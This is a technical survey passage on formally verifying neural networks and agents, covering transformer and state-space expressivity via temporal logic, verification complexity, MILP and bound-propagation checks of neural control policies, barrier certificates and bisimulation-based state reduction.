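Andy Yang, David Chiang and Dana Angluin studied networks with hard attention, in which each position attends only to the earlier position with the highest score, and ties go to the most recent one. Such a network can easily track permission by giving every g and r the same high score, so that each position attends to the latest grant or revocation and checks which it was. Li and Cotterell report that fixed-precision networks of this type are exactly as expressive as full LTL, but transformers used in practice have soft attention. Hard attention that averages over all tied positions, instead of choosing the most recent, is no more expressive than soft attention.

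#### Local attention

Some transformers restrict part of their attention to a window of recent tokens, mainly to save computation. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026) shows that this also adds expressive power. With a window of one token, local attention adds the operator Y ("at the previous position"), and a network with both global and local attention matches LTL with P and Y. Wider windows are less expressive because, without positional encoding, the network can't distinguish the last token in the window from the others.

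The formula Y g is enough to track permission in a log without idle steps. With idle steps, even P and Y together are not enough to track it, because any given formula can use Y to look back only a fixed number of steps, and the idle stretches between events can be longer than that.

One task in the 2026 experiments fits this case well. A string is correct if it consists of any sequence of the tokens a, b and d, then an a, then only c and d. If a is a grant, b a revocation, c a restricted action and d an idle step, then permission must be in force at the end, and every restricted action must come after the last grant. Networks with only global attention averaged 76.1% accuracy. Networks that combined global attention with a two-token window averaged 99.9%, and the best run rounded to 100.0%. But no run of that design stayed free of errors beyond length 455, and on average the first errors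 appeared at a length of about 200. An engineer who saw only the accuracy figures might well conclude that the network had learned the rule.

#### Positional encodings

Most current language models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate the vectors that attention compares by angles that depend on position. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect depends on whether the rotations ever repeat. If they do, the network matches LTL with P and predicates such as "this position is even". It can check that a robot tests its brakes at every even-numbered step, which full LTL can't express. The predicates don't help with permission, because all the grants and revocations might fall on even positions.

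The rotations in conventional RoPE never repeat. According to Jerad and colleagues, they help the network look back a fixed number of steps, as long as rounding doesn't blur the difference between neighboring positions. They trained networks with seven settings of conventional RoPE to decide whether a string's length is even, and none generalized to longer strings, although networks with specially built periodic rotations did. Compared with no positional encoding, six of the seven settings did better on a task that depends on the previous token, and all seven did worse on a task that depends on the distant past.

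#### Counting

Rounding also affects which logic a network matches. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) studies soft-attention transformers that round every number except the sums inside attention. These networks match a temporal logic that can count earlier positions and compare the counts. It can state, for example, that revocations have never outnumbered grants. A network with k layers corresponds to formulas with counting operators nested k deep.

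The paper proves that each additional layer makes new properties expressible. The test property, that a string consists of exactly n alternating blocks (such as aaabbaab for n = 4), requires n − 2 layers. Trained networks came close to this prediction.

| Blocks | Layers needed in theory | Accuracy, 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers | 8 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
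| 6 | 4 | 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 6 | 6% | 52% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 8 | 2% | 6% | 49% | 96% | 98% |
| 12 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 4% | 30% | 62% |

Counting therefore can't track permission with idle steps either. If a formula with d nested operators could, a slightly modified version could determine at each event whether the last event before it was a grant or a revocation. One more counting operator could then count the switches, so d + 1 layers would be enough for any number of blocks, which contradicts the theorem.

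### State-space models

State-space models are an alternative to transformers for processing sequences. Each layer keeps a memory h and updates it at every token x by the rule

h_new = gate(x) · h_old + inc(x).

If the gate can depend on the token, a single number, h, is enough to track permission. A grant sets the gate to 0 and inc to 1, so h becomes 1. A revocation sets both to 0, so h becomes 0. An idle step sets the gate to 1 and inc to 0, so h stays the same.

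In *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026) generalize this construction. They prove that state space models with fixed precision and token-dependent diagonal gates, where each memory entry has its own gate, can compute every property in LTL. These models can't check whether a string of a's has even length, because their output must eventually settle if the same token keeps repeating. Models that use the same gate for every token can check this, but Alsmann and colleagues conjecture that they can't express "since".

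State-space models with token-dependent gates can also count if their bits of precision can grow with the logarithm of the string's length. They can then recognize strings of a's followed by equally many b's and then equally many c's, which no fixed-precision state-space model can do.

| Network | Logic | Tracks permission with idle steps |
|---|---|---|
| Soft attention, all values rounded | LTL with P only | no |
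| Soft attention plus a one-token window | LTL with P and Y | no |
| Soft attention with periodic positions | LTL with P and predicates such as "even" | no |
| Soft attention, sums not rounded | temporal logic with counting | no |
| Hard attention to the most recent best match | full LTL | yes |
| State-space model with token-dependent gates | at least full LTL | yes |

### The cost of checking a network

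The basic verification problem for a classifier is to decide whether it accepts at least one input. Suppose we build a network that accepts a log exactly when a given policy would enter the aisle without permission. The policy is safe on every log if the network accepts none.

Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange proved that this problem is undecidable for the idealised transformer encoders that theorists often study. Without limits on precision or input length, an encoder can check whether a string describes a correct tiling of an unbounded area, much as the grid formulas in the previous section describe an endless computation. The problem becomes decidable for quantized encoders, whose numbers have a fixed width, but it remains computationally hard. Sälzer and colleagues found that it is NEXPTIME-hard for some classes of these encoders and solvable in NEXPTIME for others.

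Quantized graph networks are somewhat easier to check. In 2025, Sälzer, François Schwarzentruber and Nicolas Troquard proved that verifying them is PSPACE-complete, the same complexity as satisfiability for LTL. With a global readout, the problem becomes coNEXPTIME-complete, as hard as proving that a C² formula has no model.

These results describe the worst case over all networks of a given kind, so a particular trained network may be much easier to check. They also cover only a single pass through the network, whereas an agent's outputs affect its later inputs.

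### From a matching logic to a verified network

Li and Cotterell's 2025 theorem shows that every transformer meeting its assumptions has an equivalent past-only formula. Checking whether such a formula is satisfiable is decidable and takes little computation compared with other problems in this field.

Suppose a formula contains P at most m times and is true of some string. For each part P ψ, mark the first position where ψ is true, then delete every unmarked position. The formula is still true of the shorter string, because P ψ is true at a position exactly when the first position where ψ is true comes before it, and that first position was kept. So any formula that is true of some string is true of one with at most m tokens. A verifier can guess a string of that length and check it, so deciding whether a formula is true of any string is in NP.

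Li and Cotterell's translation produces a formula too large for anyone to write down. It lists every combination of values that a layer can receive. Even the tiny transformer in their experiments has 64 numbers at each position, and at 32 bits per number these have 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible combinations, or about 10⁶¹⁶. The formula must also count nonzero attention weights up to a threshold of more than 10³⁷, and the simple way to do this nests one P for each weight counted. The paper proves that the formula exists but gives no bound on its size.

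A better translation might produce much smaller formulas, for instance by describing the bits of each number instead of listing its values. But there is probably a limit to how small they can get. No polynomial-time translation into past-only formulas exists for the encoders that are NEXPTIME-hard to check, because it would put their verification problem in NP, and NEXPTIME contains problems outside NP. This doesn't settle the question for Li and Cotterell's networks, because those encoders don't meet exactly the same assumptions.

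The main obstacle to verifying real transformers is computation time, not decidability. A transformer with a maximum context length has finitely many possible inputs, so an algorithm could in principle try them all. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs. The matching theorem would help in practice only if it led to a much faster method than trying every input, and so far it hasn't.

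The theorem also does not show which formula a trained network computes. The transformer that reached 90% on the task similar to permission computes some past-only formula exactly, but it is the wrong formula. To find out where the transformer goes wrong, an engineer still has to analyse its weights or test it.

The impossibility results are easier to use because they hold for any weights. If a requirement lies outside the matching logic, training cannot produce a network that meets the assumptions and satisfies the requirement on inputs of every length. A designer who needs to track permission can then choose a different architecture, or have ordinary software record the current permission in every log entry so that the network only has to read the latest one, which takes a single Y operator.

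Agents that write intermediate steps into their context may be able to keep such a record themselves. The theorems about single passes don't cover this, and Li and Cotterell cite several proofs that intermediate steps make transformers more expressive. A verifier also has more to check when an agent can behave in more ways, since an early mistake in the agent's record can affect everything it does afterwards.

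## Checking a neural agent against a temporal formula

Suppose a robot steers down the middle of an aisle, and a verifier has proved that each step adds a steering error of at most 1 cm, whatever the sensor noise. We can't tell from this bound alone whether the robot will hit a wall 40 cm away. If nothing corrects the errors and they all go the same way, the robot can reach the wall in 40 steps. If the policy also halves the robot's distance from the centre at every step, the same bound means that an offset of d cm becomes at most d/2 + 1 cm, so a robot that starts in the centre always stays within 2 cm of it.

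Marzari and colleagues call the analysis of single decisions "step-wise" and point out that it ignores everything that happens after the decision. Testing single decisions for robustness can also mislead, because a policy that drives at a person on every reading within the noise bound passes the test, and another policy may fail it only because of readings that never occur in a run.

To check whole runs, a verifier has to follow the closed loop in which the policy's action changes the environment and the environment's new state determines the next observation. The method of Hosseini and colleagues requires every part of this loop to be described by linear inequalities. Most physical environments don't have equations of this form, so engineers replace the equations with piecewise-linear approximations. The result then applies to the approximate environment.

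### Bounds and exact constraints

The small recurrent network from the first section shows how the main methods differ. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. At each step, it computes y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), then updates its memory z, which starts at 0, to ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z). The claim is that z never exceeds 2.

With intervals, bound propagation raises the upper limit on z by 1 at each step, so it proves the claim for two steps and returns "unknown" for the third. It can't conclude that the claim is false, because the limits may allow values that the network never produces.

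Limits that are linear functions of the inputs work better. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, y₂ is exactly x₁ + x₂. The straight line that joins the ends of ReLU's graph between −1 and 1 gives y₁ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Together these imply

y₁ − y₂ ≤ ½ − 3x₁/2 − x₂/2 ≤ ½.

The upper limit on z now grows by ½ at each step, so the claim can be proved for four steps but not five. The true value of z is still 0. Both versions eventually fail because each step starts from limits that are already too wide.

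Engineers met this problem in physical systems long before neural networks. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls it the wrapping effect. For example, a square that turns by 45 degrees needs an upright box √2 times as wide to enclose it. If the method turns the latest box and encloses it in a new one at every step, the box is 32 times as wide after ten steps, although the square never grows. Newer tools use polynomials or more flexible shapes instead of boxes. The paper reports that methods of this type have mostly succeeded in small simulations, such as those of quadrotors and simplified cars.

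The exact alternative is to write down constraints for every step and ask a solver for a run that violates the claim. Most of the constraints are ordinary linear equations. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, encode y = ReLU(v), for v between l and u, as

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ v − l(1 − δ),

where δ is 0 or 1. If δ = 1, the constraints force y = v, and if δ = 0, they force y = 0. A set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers is called a mixed-integer linear program (MILP).

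Three steps of the recurrent network contain nine ReLU units, so a solver may have to consider up to 2⁹ = 512 combinations of δ values. Bound propagation shows that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so y₂ needs no δ at any step, and 2⁶ = 64 combinations remain. Hosseini and colleagues call this adaptive splitting. The solver then finds that the largest possible z after three steps is 0.

Earlier tools turned a recurrent network into a feedforward one by copying it for every step, and the result quickly became too large. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) instead defines the constraints for each step from those for the previous one, which requires fewer variables.

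### Unrolling, lassos and invariants

Bound propagation and MILP check properties over a fixed number of steps, but "always" (G) and "eventually" (F) have no such limit. Verifiers have three main ways to handle this mismatch.

**Bounded unrolling** checks the first k steps. It refutes G φ if it finds a state where φ fails, but k good steps don't prove G φ. It proves F φ if every run reaches φ within k steps, but a run that hasn't reached φ by then may still do so later. Sometimes F φ is true but no k is large enough to prove it. For example, every run from the dock with one branch for every number n, from the section on bisimulation, halts, but for any k, some run takes more than k steps.

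**Lasso search** looks for a run that returns to an earlier state, including the same hidden state, without ever satisfying φ. The system can repeat this loop forever, so F φ is false. The search needs exact constraints, because approximate bounds may allow loops that the real system doesn't have. It can also miss violations, because real-valued states may never repeat. For example, if a memory m starts at 1 and halves at every step, it never reaches 0, so F (m ≤ 0) is false, but the search finds no loop because m never returns to an earlier value.

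A lasso must repeat a state within one run. Hosseini and colleagues define it this way, but their pseudocode tests only whether the sets of states reachable at two different times overlap. Suppose m can start anywhere from 1 to 4 and still halves at every step. The value 2 is then possible both at the start and one step later, but no run repeats a state. An implementation that followed the pseudocode literally would report that F (m ≤ ½) is false, even though every run satisfies it.

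An **inductive invariant** is a set of states, of the kind Inv(x) described earlier, that contains every initial state and that no step can leave. If φ is true throughout the set, G φ is true. If φ is false throughout the set, no run ever reaches a state where φ is true, so F φ is false.

For the recurrent network, "z is at most 2" is itself an invariant, because y₁ − y₂ is never positive and z can't increase. Hosseini and Lomuscio's 2023 method tests whether the requirement is an invariant. Some true requirements fail this test because an unreachable state may satisfy the requirement and still lead to a violation.

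The 2025 method searches for an invariant from two directions. One search starts with the initial states and adds the states reachable after one step, two steps and so on, until a step adds nothing new. For the recurrent network, this search starts with z = 0 and finds no other value after one step, which proves the claim for runs of any length. With interval bounds, the same search would never finish, because the upper limit on z would keep growing.

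The other search starts from every conceivable state and follows them all forward until only states that satisfy φ remain. It also checks the first few steps from the real initial states. This search fails for the recurrent network if its memory could in principle hold 10, because the input x₁ = 0 would keep it at 10 forever. It works for the halving memory. If m can be anything from 0 to 8 and the requirement is m ≤ 2, two steps are enough, whereas the search from the initial state m = 1 never finishes because ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on are all new states.

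| Method | Possible verdicts for G φ | Possible verdicts for F φ |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded unrolling | false, unknown | true, unknown |
| Lasso search | unknown | false, unknown |
| Inductive invariant | true, unknown | false, unknown |

These verdicts assume the verifier uses exact constraints. With bound propagation, lasso search can't be used, and unrolling can't refute G φ because the violating run it finds may not exist. Practical tools combine the methods. Hosseini and colleagues' algorithm for "always" formulas, for example, unrolls the system while looking for an invariant, so it can return any of the three verdicts.

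### Which problems an algorithm can settle

Checking LTL formulas about a fixed number of steps is decidable because one MILP can describe all runs of that length together with the negation of the whole formula. The formula holds exactly when the MILP has no solution. Hosseini and colleagues' proof instead checks the parts of a formula separately and combines the answers, which doesn't work for "or". For example, every run of the delivery robot satisfies X clear ∨ X person, but neither half is true of every run. The theorem still holds by the single-MILP argument.

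Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, because a recurrent network can simulate any computer program. The proof relies on earlier work by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, has a tape of symbols and a head that moves along it. The network can store the tape on each side of the head as a stack of symbols, and each stack as one real number q. In one such encoding, the number is written in base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. If the top symbol is 0, q lies between ¼ and ½, and if it is 1, q lies between ¾ and 1. The network can therefore read the top symbol as

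top = ReLU(4q − 2) − ReLU(4q − 3).

It can remove that symbol by replacing q with 4q − 1 − 2·top, and add a symbol b by replacing q with (q + 1 + 2b)/4.

Suppose the environment copies the agent's action into its next state, and one number in that state signals that the machine has halted. Then "the signal eventually appears" is true exactly when the machine halts, which no algorithm can decide for every machine. Because the system has only one run, "the signal never appears" is true exactly when the first formula is false, so it is undecidable too.

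In their 2020 paper on non-deterministic environments, Akintunde and colleagues reach the same conclusion for policies without memory, since the environment can store the numbers instead. Hosseini and colleagues agree with a later version of this result but dispute its proof, which uses ReLUs to build a function with a jump. This is impossible because any combination of finitely many ReLUs and linear functions is continuous. The base-4 encoding avoids the problem because q never falls between ½ and ¾, so a continuous function can change from 0 to 1 in that gap.

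The undecidability argument also depends on numbers of unlimited precision. If a real computer runs both the policy and a simulated environment, the system has finitely many states and the problem is decidable, but there are far too many states to list.

#### Branching and strategies

In the same paper, Akintunde and colleagues study a bounded form of CTL with the operators EXᵏ ("on some run, after k steps") and AXᵏ ("on every run, after k steps"). Policies are feedforward ReLU networks, and the environment has at most b possible successors for each state and action. Verification is PSPACE-hard and in coNEXPTIME, so checking for a violation is in NEXPTIME.

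The lower bound comes from encoding statements such as "for every p there is a q such that …", whose variables are true or false. The environment can set one variable at each step, where AX expresses "for every" and EX expresses "there is". The upper bound comes from the size of the MILP. Expressing AX requires a copy of the remaining constraints for each successor, so with b successors per state, k nested operators may need bᵏ copies.

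Bounded safety is easier to check, and the problem is coNP-complete. It is in coNP because a violation is a single run with a short description. It is coNP-hard even for one step, because one-step checks of ReLU networks can encode Boolean satisfiability.

Akintunde and colleagues prove that verification against a bounded form of ATL is also PSPACE-hard and in coNEXPTIME. They leave open whether a formula that fails for some initial state always fails for an initial state with a short description. If so, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

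### Experiments with neural agents

Akintunde and colleagues tested their CTL method on VerticalCAS, the advisory system from the two-aircraft study described earlier, with only one aircraft equipped. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each has five hidden layers of 20 units. The pilot's aircraft starts about 130 feet above the other one and is descending towards it. The formula requires the two to be more than 100 feet apart vertically after k seconds. The pilot may respond with one of three accelerations at each step, so there are 3ᵏ possible sequences of responses. The tool creates a separate MILP for each sequence and solves them in parallel.

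| Steps | Descent at 19.5 ft/s | Descent at 28.5 ft/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | true, 0.6 s | true, 0.7 s |
| 2 | true, 2.9 s | false, 1.4 s |
| 3 | true, 10.7 s | false, 1.8 s |
| 4 | true, 39.6 s | false, 2.6 s |
| 5 | true, 145.6 s | false, 3.8 s |
| 6 | true, 797.4 s | true, 568.8 s |

The tool finds violations much faster than it proves their absence, because one bad combination is enough to show a violation, while a proof must cover all 3ᵏ. With every combination in a single MILP, the solver was still running after two hours on some four-step problems. In the faster descent, a check at step 6 alone would miss the violation, because the aircraft are far enough apart at that moment but were too close for the previous four seconds.

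A verdict of "true" covers only the three accelerations in the model, whereas a real pilot can choose any value in a range. The formula can also be false without a collision. In one counterexample, the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically but still have 22 seconds before they are close horizontally.

#### Policies with memory

Hosseini and colleagues verified recurrent policies for standard simulated tasks, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per check. For a lunar lander whose policy has two recurrent layers of 32 units, they checked whether the craft tilts by less than 6 degrees after a given number of steps.

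| Steps | One network copy per step | Recursive MILP | Recursive MILP with bound propagation and splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 s | 5.8 s | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 413.8 s | 25.6 s | 0.2 s |
| 5 | 8,648.9 s | 77.7 s | 50.4 s |
| 7 | timed out | 147.6 s | 100.7 s |
| 10 | timed out | 1,392.0 s | 396.2 s |

The paper reports a speedup of about an order of magnitude over recursive MILP for larger numbers of steps, but its figures show a speedup of between 2 and 4 times at nine and ten steps. The speedup is much larger for the first few steps, where bound propagation alone is sometimes enough to answer the question.

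These checks are at a fixed step, but for cart pole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, the researchers looked for invariants that would prove the pole stays up forever. They succeeded within 12 seconds per formula for a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units. For a policy with one layer of 16 units, the tool refuted every formula, taking about 2 to 3 seconds each. The printed formula limits the pole's angle on only one side, so a complete check would also need to limit the other.

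A policy with one layer of 32 units was much harder to verify. The tool took 41.3 seconds to find an invariant for the strictest limit on the angle, 4.5 degrees, but timed out for limits of 6 and 18 degrees. A pole that never leans more than 4.5 degrees also never leans more than 6 or 18, so the first proof covers all three limits. The tool doesn't use this because it checks each formula separately.

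"Eventually" formulas took longer still to check. The task was to swing a pendulum upright from an uncertain starting position, and the tool searched up to 20 steps. Bound propagation alone settled none of the cases. Checking a policy with one layer of 20 units took between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds. For a policy with two layers of 10 units, the tool took 8,626 seconds with the loosest definition of "upright" and timed out with the three stricter ones.

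### Tools for one-step checks

Most available tools still check one step at a time. In Marzari and colleagues' comparison table, only three entries cover several steps. The survey's speed tests, which include methods from the 2023 neural network verification competition (VNN-COMP), check resistance to sensor noise at a single step. On a standard aircraft benchmark, many tools performed about equally well. On other reinforcement-learning policies, bound-propagation tools scaled better than exact solvers, and α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl looked especially promising. The competition has run again since then, so the ranking may have changed. Marzari and colleagues report that multi-step verification has no standard benchmark.

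The survey also compares tools that find all the inputs on which a policy chooses an unsafe action, rather than a single counterexample. Engineers can use this unsafe region to retrain the policy or build a guard. Exact enumeration is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a Boolean formula. Approximate methods may miss part of the region. Two of the approximate methods below, ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe, are probabilistic and may also include safe inputs.

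| Task | Method | Share of unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS (aircraft) | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS (aircraft) | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS (aircraft) | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS (aircraft) | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
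| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On VCAS, RF-ProVe was about 21,000 times as fast as exact enumeration, but it missed almost a tenth of the unsafe region. This is probably good enough to show engineers where a policy needs more training. However, a guard that blocked only the unsafe inputs RF-ProVe found would still let the policy act unsafely on the ones it missed.

### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

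Control engineers often prove safety with a certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state. A barrier function B is at most 0 at every initial state and above 0 at every unsafe state, and no step takes the system from a state where B is at most 0 to one where it is above 0. The states with B ≤ 0 therefore form an inductive invariant. For the robot that halves its offset d, B(d) = |d| − 2 is a barrier function.

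A Lyapunov function V proves that a system stabilizes. It is never negative, and it decreases along every run until the system reaches a target. A decrease alone doesn't prove an "eventually" formula, because V could keep shrinking without the system ever reaching the target, just as a memory value that halves at each step never reaches 0. But if V falls by at least some fixed positive amount c at each step outside the target, a run that starts with V = v must reach the target within about v/c steps.

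These functions are difficult to find by hand when the policy is a neural network, so researchers often train another network to represent one. Training penalises violations of the conditions on a finite sample of states, so the function may violate them elsewhere. Suppose training produced |d| − 1.5 for the robot. This looks right on runs with small steering errors, but an offset of 1.5 cm can grow to 1.75 cm when the error is at its maximum of 1 cm.

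Manganaris and colleagues describe a common remedy. A solver searches for a state that breaks one of the conditions, the researchers add that state to the training data, and they repeat the process until the solver proves that no such state exists. Training can use recorded runs instead of a model of the environment, but the proof needs a model, or at least reliable limits on what can happen next, because the condition covers every possible step.

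A certificate can be much easier to check than a long run because each condition concerns at most one step. But the solver has to handle the policy, the environment and the certificate together. Marzari and colleagues conclude that these methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". Certificates also cover fewer requirements than LTL does. Standard ones can show that a system stays within a region or settles near a target, but the requirement "whenever a person appears, the robot halts within five steps" needs a different construction or extra state variables that record elapsed time.

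## Replacing a system with a smaller exactly equivalent one

A certificate reduces the work of verification by allowing it to be done one step at a time. Another way to reduce the work is to first merge all bisimilar states, which gives a smaller system called the quotient. A formula of modal logic, CTL* or the mu-calculus has the same truth value in both systems if it uses only the labels chosen for the merge. Proofs and counterexamples found for the quotient therefore also apply to the original system.

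### Partition refinement

The standard algorithm for finite systems is partition refinement. It starts by putting all states with the same labels into one block. If some states in a block have an arrow into another block, or back into their own, and the rest don't, it splits the block into those two groups. When no block can be split further, the states in each block are bisimilar, and each block becomes one state of the quotient.

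If "collision" is the only label for the delivery robot under its safe policy, the first blocks are {D, C, P, H} and {X}. Every arrow from the first block leads back into it, so the algorithm stops at once. The reachable states have merged into a single state with a loop. This quotient is enough to prove G ¬collision, but a robot that never leaves the dock has the same quotient.

If we add the label "person", the algorithm starts with {P}, {D, C, H} and {X}. D has an arrow to P, but C and H don't, so the second block splits into {D} and {C, H}. C and H both lead only to D, so no more splits are needed. We can now use the quotient to show that after a person appears, at least two steps pass before the next one, but we can't use it to show that the robot halts for people, because C and H are in the same block.

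If the label is "halted" instead of "person", no reachable states merge. Only H is labelled "halted", only P leads to H, and only D leads to P, which leaves C by itself. One label can therefore separate every state, because states with the same labels can still have different futures. Designers have to choose labels that cover every question they will ask later, and each extra label may make the quotient larger.

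Partition refinement examines every state, so it saves nothing if engineers only need to check whether a collision is reachable. It helps more when they check many formulas or combine several systems. Ten copies of the robot running side by side have 4¹⁰ reachable combinations of states, or about a million. With the labels "person" and "collision", ten copies of the quotient have 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

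### Ignoring repeated steps

Suppose a robot can move at any whole-number speed n, slows down by 1 at every step, and has only the labels "moving" and "halted". Partition refinement first separates speed 1 from the other speeds, because only speed 1 leads straight to "halted". It then separates speed 2, then speed 3, and never finishes. Some versions of the algorithm represent infinite blocks by formulas, but Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer (2024), in *Bisimulation Learning*, point out that each split then requires eliminating quantifiers, which takes a lot of computation. Even with formulas, the algorithm wouldn't finish on this robot, because there are infinitely many blocks.

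Often it doesn't matter how many steps the robot takes to stop. A stutter-insensitive bisimulation relates two states with the same labels if, for every run from one, some run from the other visits the same blocks in the same order, even if the runs stay in each block for different numbers of steps. Under this relation, the braking robot needs only two blocks, "moving" and "halted".

The quotient must not have a loop on "moving", or it would contain a run in which the robot never halts. A block therefore gets a loop only if every state in it has a successor in the same block. Speed 1 has no successor in "moving", so that block gets no loop.

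Michael Browne, Edmund Clarke and Orna Grumberg proved in 1988 that these quotients preserve every CTL* formula without the operator X ("next"), which includes every LTL and CTL formula without X. For the delivery robot with the labels "person" and "collision", D, C and H now merge, since each can lead to a person later and each can also avoid one forever. The formula G (person → XX ¬person) is true of the robot, because the robot passes through H and D after P. The formula is false in the quotient, which can go from P to the merged block and back to P in two steps.

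Without X, the logic also cannot express deadlines. The quotient can show that the robot eventually halts for a person, but not that it halts at the next step. Designers can store a step counter in the state and add a "late" label, but the quotient then has to keep track of the counter.

### Learning the blocks from samples

Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer's method guesses the blocks from a few sample states and then checks the guess on all states. It applies to deterministic systems, in which every state has one successor. The method looks for three functions:

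- a classifier f, which assigns every state to one of finitely many classes;
- a function g, which gives the next class for each class;
- a ranking function h for each class, which assigns a whole number, 0 or more, to every state.

For every state s in class c with successor s′, these functions must meet two conditions. If g(c) is a different class d, then s′ must either be in d or stay in c with a lower rank than s. If s′ is in a different class d, then g(c) must be d. Ranks are whole numbers and can't decrease forever, so if g(c) is a different class d, every state in c eventually reaches d.

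A program called the learner proposes functions that meet both conditions on the samples. Its classifier is a decision tree whose first tests separate states with different labels. A second program, the verifier, then checks the whole state space. As in certificate training, every counterexample is added to the samples and the learner proposes new functions, until the verifier proves that no counterexamples remain. The classes then form a valid quotient. Both programs use an SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a formula with arithmetic or proves that none exist.

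One example is a program that takes two integers, x and y, and keeps subtracting the smaller from the larger until they are equal. If x and y are positive, this is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, and it stops. If x = 1 and y = 0, it subtracts 0 forever.

Suppose the learner tries to put all running states in one class. From (2, 1) the program moves to (1, 1) and stops, so g has to lead from "running" to "stopped". But (1, 0) leads back to itself, so its rank can't decrease. No choice of functions fits both samples, so the method adds a layer to the decision tree to split the class. The final tree separates the running states in which both numbers are positive from the rest. For the positive states, x + y can be the ranking function, because every subtraction lowers it by at least 1.

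The method is sound because the verifier covers every state, but it may never finish. If the braking robot also has labels for even and odd speeds, it has no finite quotient. The formula F (even ∧ F (odd ∧ F halted)) is true only at speeds of 2 or more, and longer formulas of this kind distinguish all the higher speeds from one another.

#### Several possible successors

Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Bisimulation Learning*, extend the method to systems in which a state can have up to some fixed number k of successors. The ranking function r now applies to pairs of states. Whenever s and t are in the same class and s can move to s′, at least one of the following must hold:

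1. t can move to a state in the same class as s′.
2. s′ is still in the class of s, and r(s′, s′) < r(s, s).
3. t can move to some t′ in its own class, and r(s′, t′) < r(s′, t).

In the first case, t matches the move immediately. In the second, s has moved without changing class, so t doesn't have to move yet. In the third, t takes a step within its class before matching the move. The decreasing ranks prevent either kind of delay from continuing forever. Because k is fixed, the solver can replace "t can move to" with a list of at most k options.

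### Results against other tools

The 2024 experiments include TTEthernet, a protocol that synchronizes the clocks of several devices. The devices send their clock values to a master, which sends back the median. One formula requires the clocks to stay within a fixed distance of each other, and another requires them to agree repeatedly. The comparison tool, nuXmv, can either store sets of states as compact diagrams (BDDs) or search for an inductive invariant (IC3). The time limit was 500 seconds.

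| States | IC3, stay close | BDDs, stay close | BDDs, keep agreeing | Bisimulation learning, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
| 2.5 million | timed out | 1.8 s | 31 s | 1.2 s |
| 250 million | timed out | 193 s | timed out | 1.6 s |

The larger versions divide each second into more steps, which suits bisimulation learning because the system just stays longer in each class. In the 2025 paper's rerun, BDDs took 57 seconds instead of 193, still far more than bisimulation learning needed.

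Abate and colleagues checked whether programs terminate. Their method took about as long as specialised tools and also identified exactly which inputs lead to termination. The specialised tools only determine whether a program terminates on every input.

The branching version had its clearest advantage on CTL and CTL* formulas about infinite-state programs, where the only competing tool was T2. The detailed results cover 93 formulas about 22 programs, and T2 timed out on 17 of the formulas. Bisimulation learning timed out on one program, for which T2 checked all four formulas in under eight seconds each.

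The choice of labels may also have affected these times. Bisimulation learning took 1.3 seconds on a program called P4 when the formulas tested two of its variables, but timed out in another comparison where they tested three. Abate and colleagues don't explain the difference, but more labels can require more classes.

### What neural policies would require

The systems in these experiments are mostly programs and protocols with integer variables, and none is a neural policy. The closest to one are three models of two robots that have to avoid each other. Bisimulation learning took between 0.5 and 1 second on each model, but nuXmv took at most 0.03 seconds per formula.

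Several parts of the method would have to change for a neural agent. Its states usually contain real numbers, so ranks would have to fall by at least a fixed amount at each step, as with Lyapunov functions. A noisy sensor can return infinitely many readings, so the number of successors has no fixed bound k. The verifier compares pairs of states, so each query would contain at least two copies of the policy, each with all its ReLU units.

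The number of classes is another obstacle. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) reports that useful models of continuous systems typically need many abstract states, which makes an SMT-based learner "excessively slow". That paper doesn't even require exact equivalence. Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer propose neural classifiers as a more flexible alternative to decision trees, but the solver would then have to reason about the classifier network too.

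### The smallest world an agent can't tell from the original

So far, the system has included the agent's policy. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) leave the policy out and ask how far developers can shrink a simulated environment used to test an agent. They define the agent's interface as the probability of every sequence of outcomes (whatever reaches the agent, such as sensor readings or rewards), given every sequence of actions. No agent, however capable, can tell apart two world models with the same interface.

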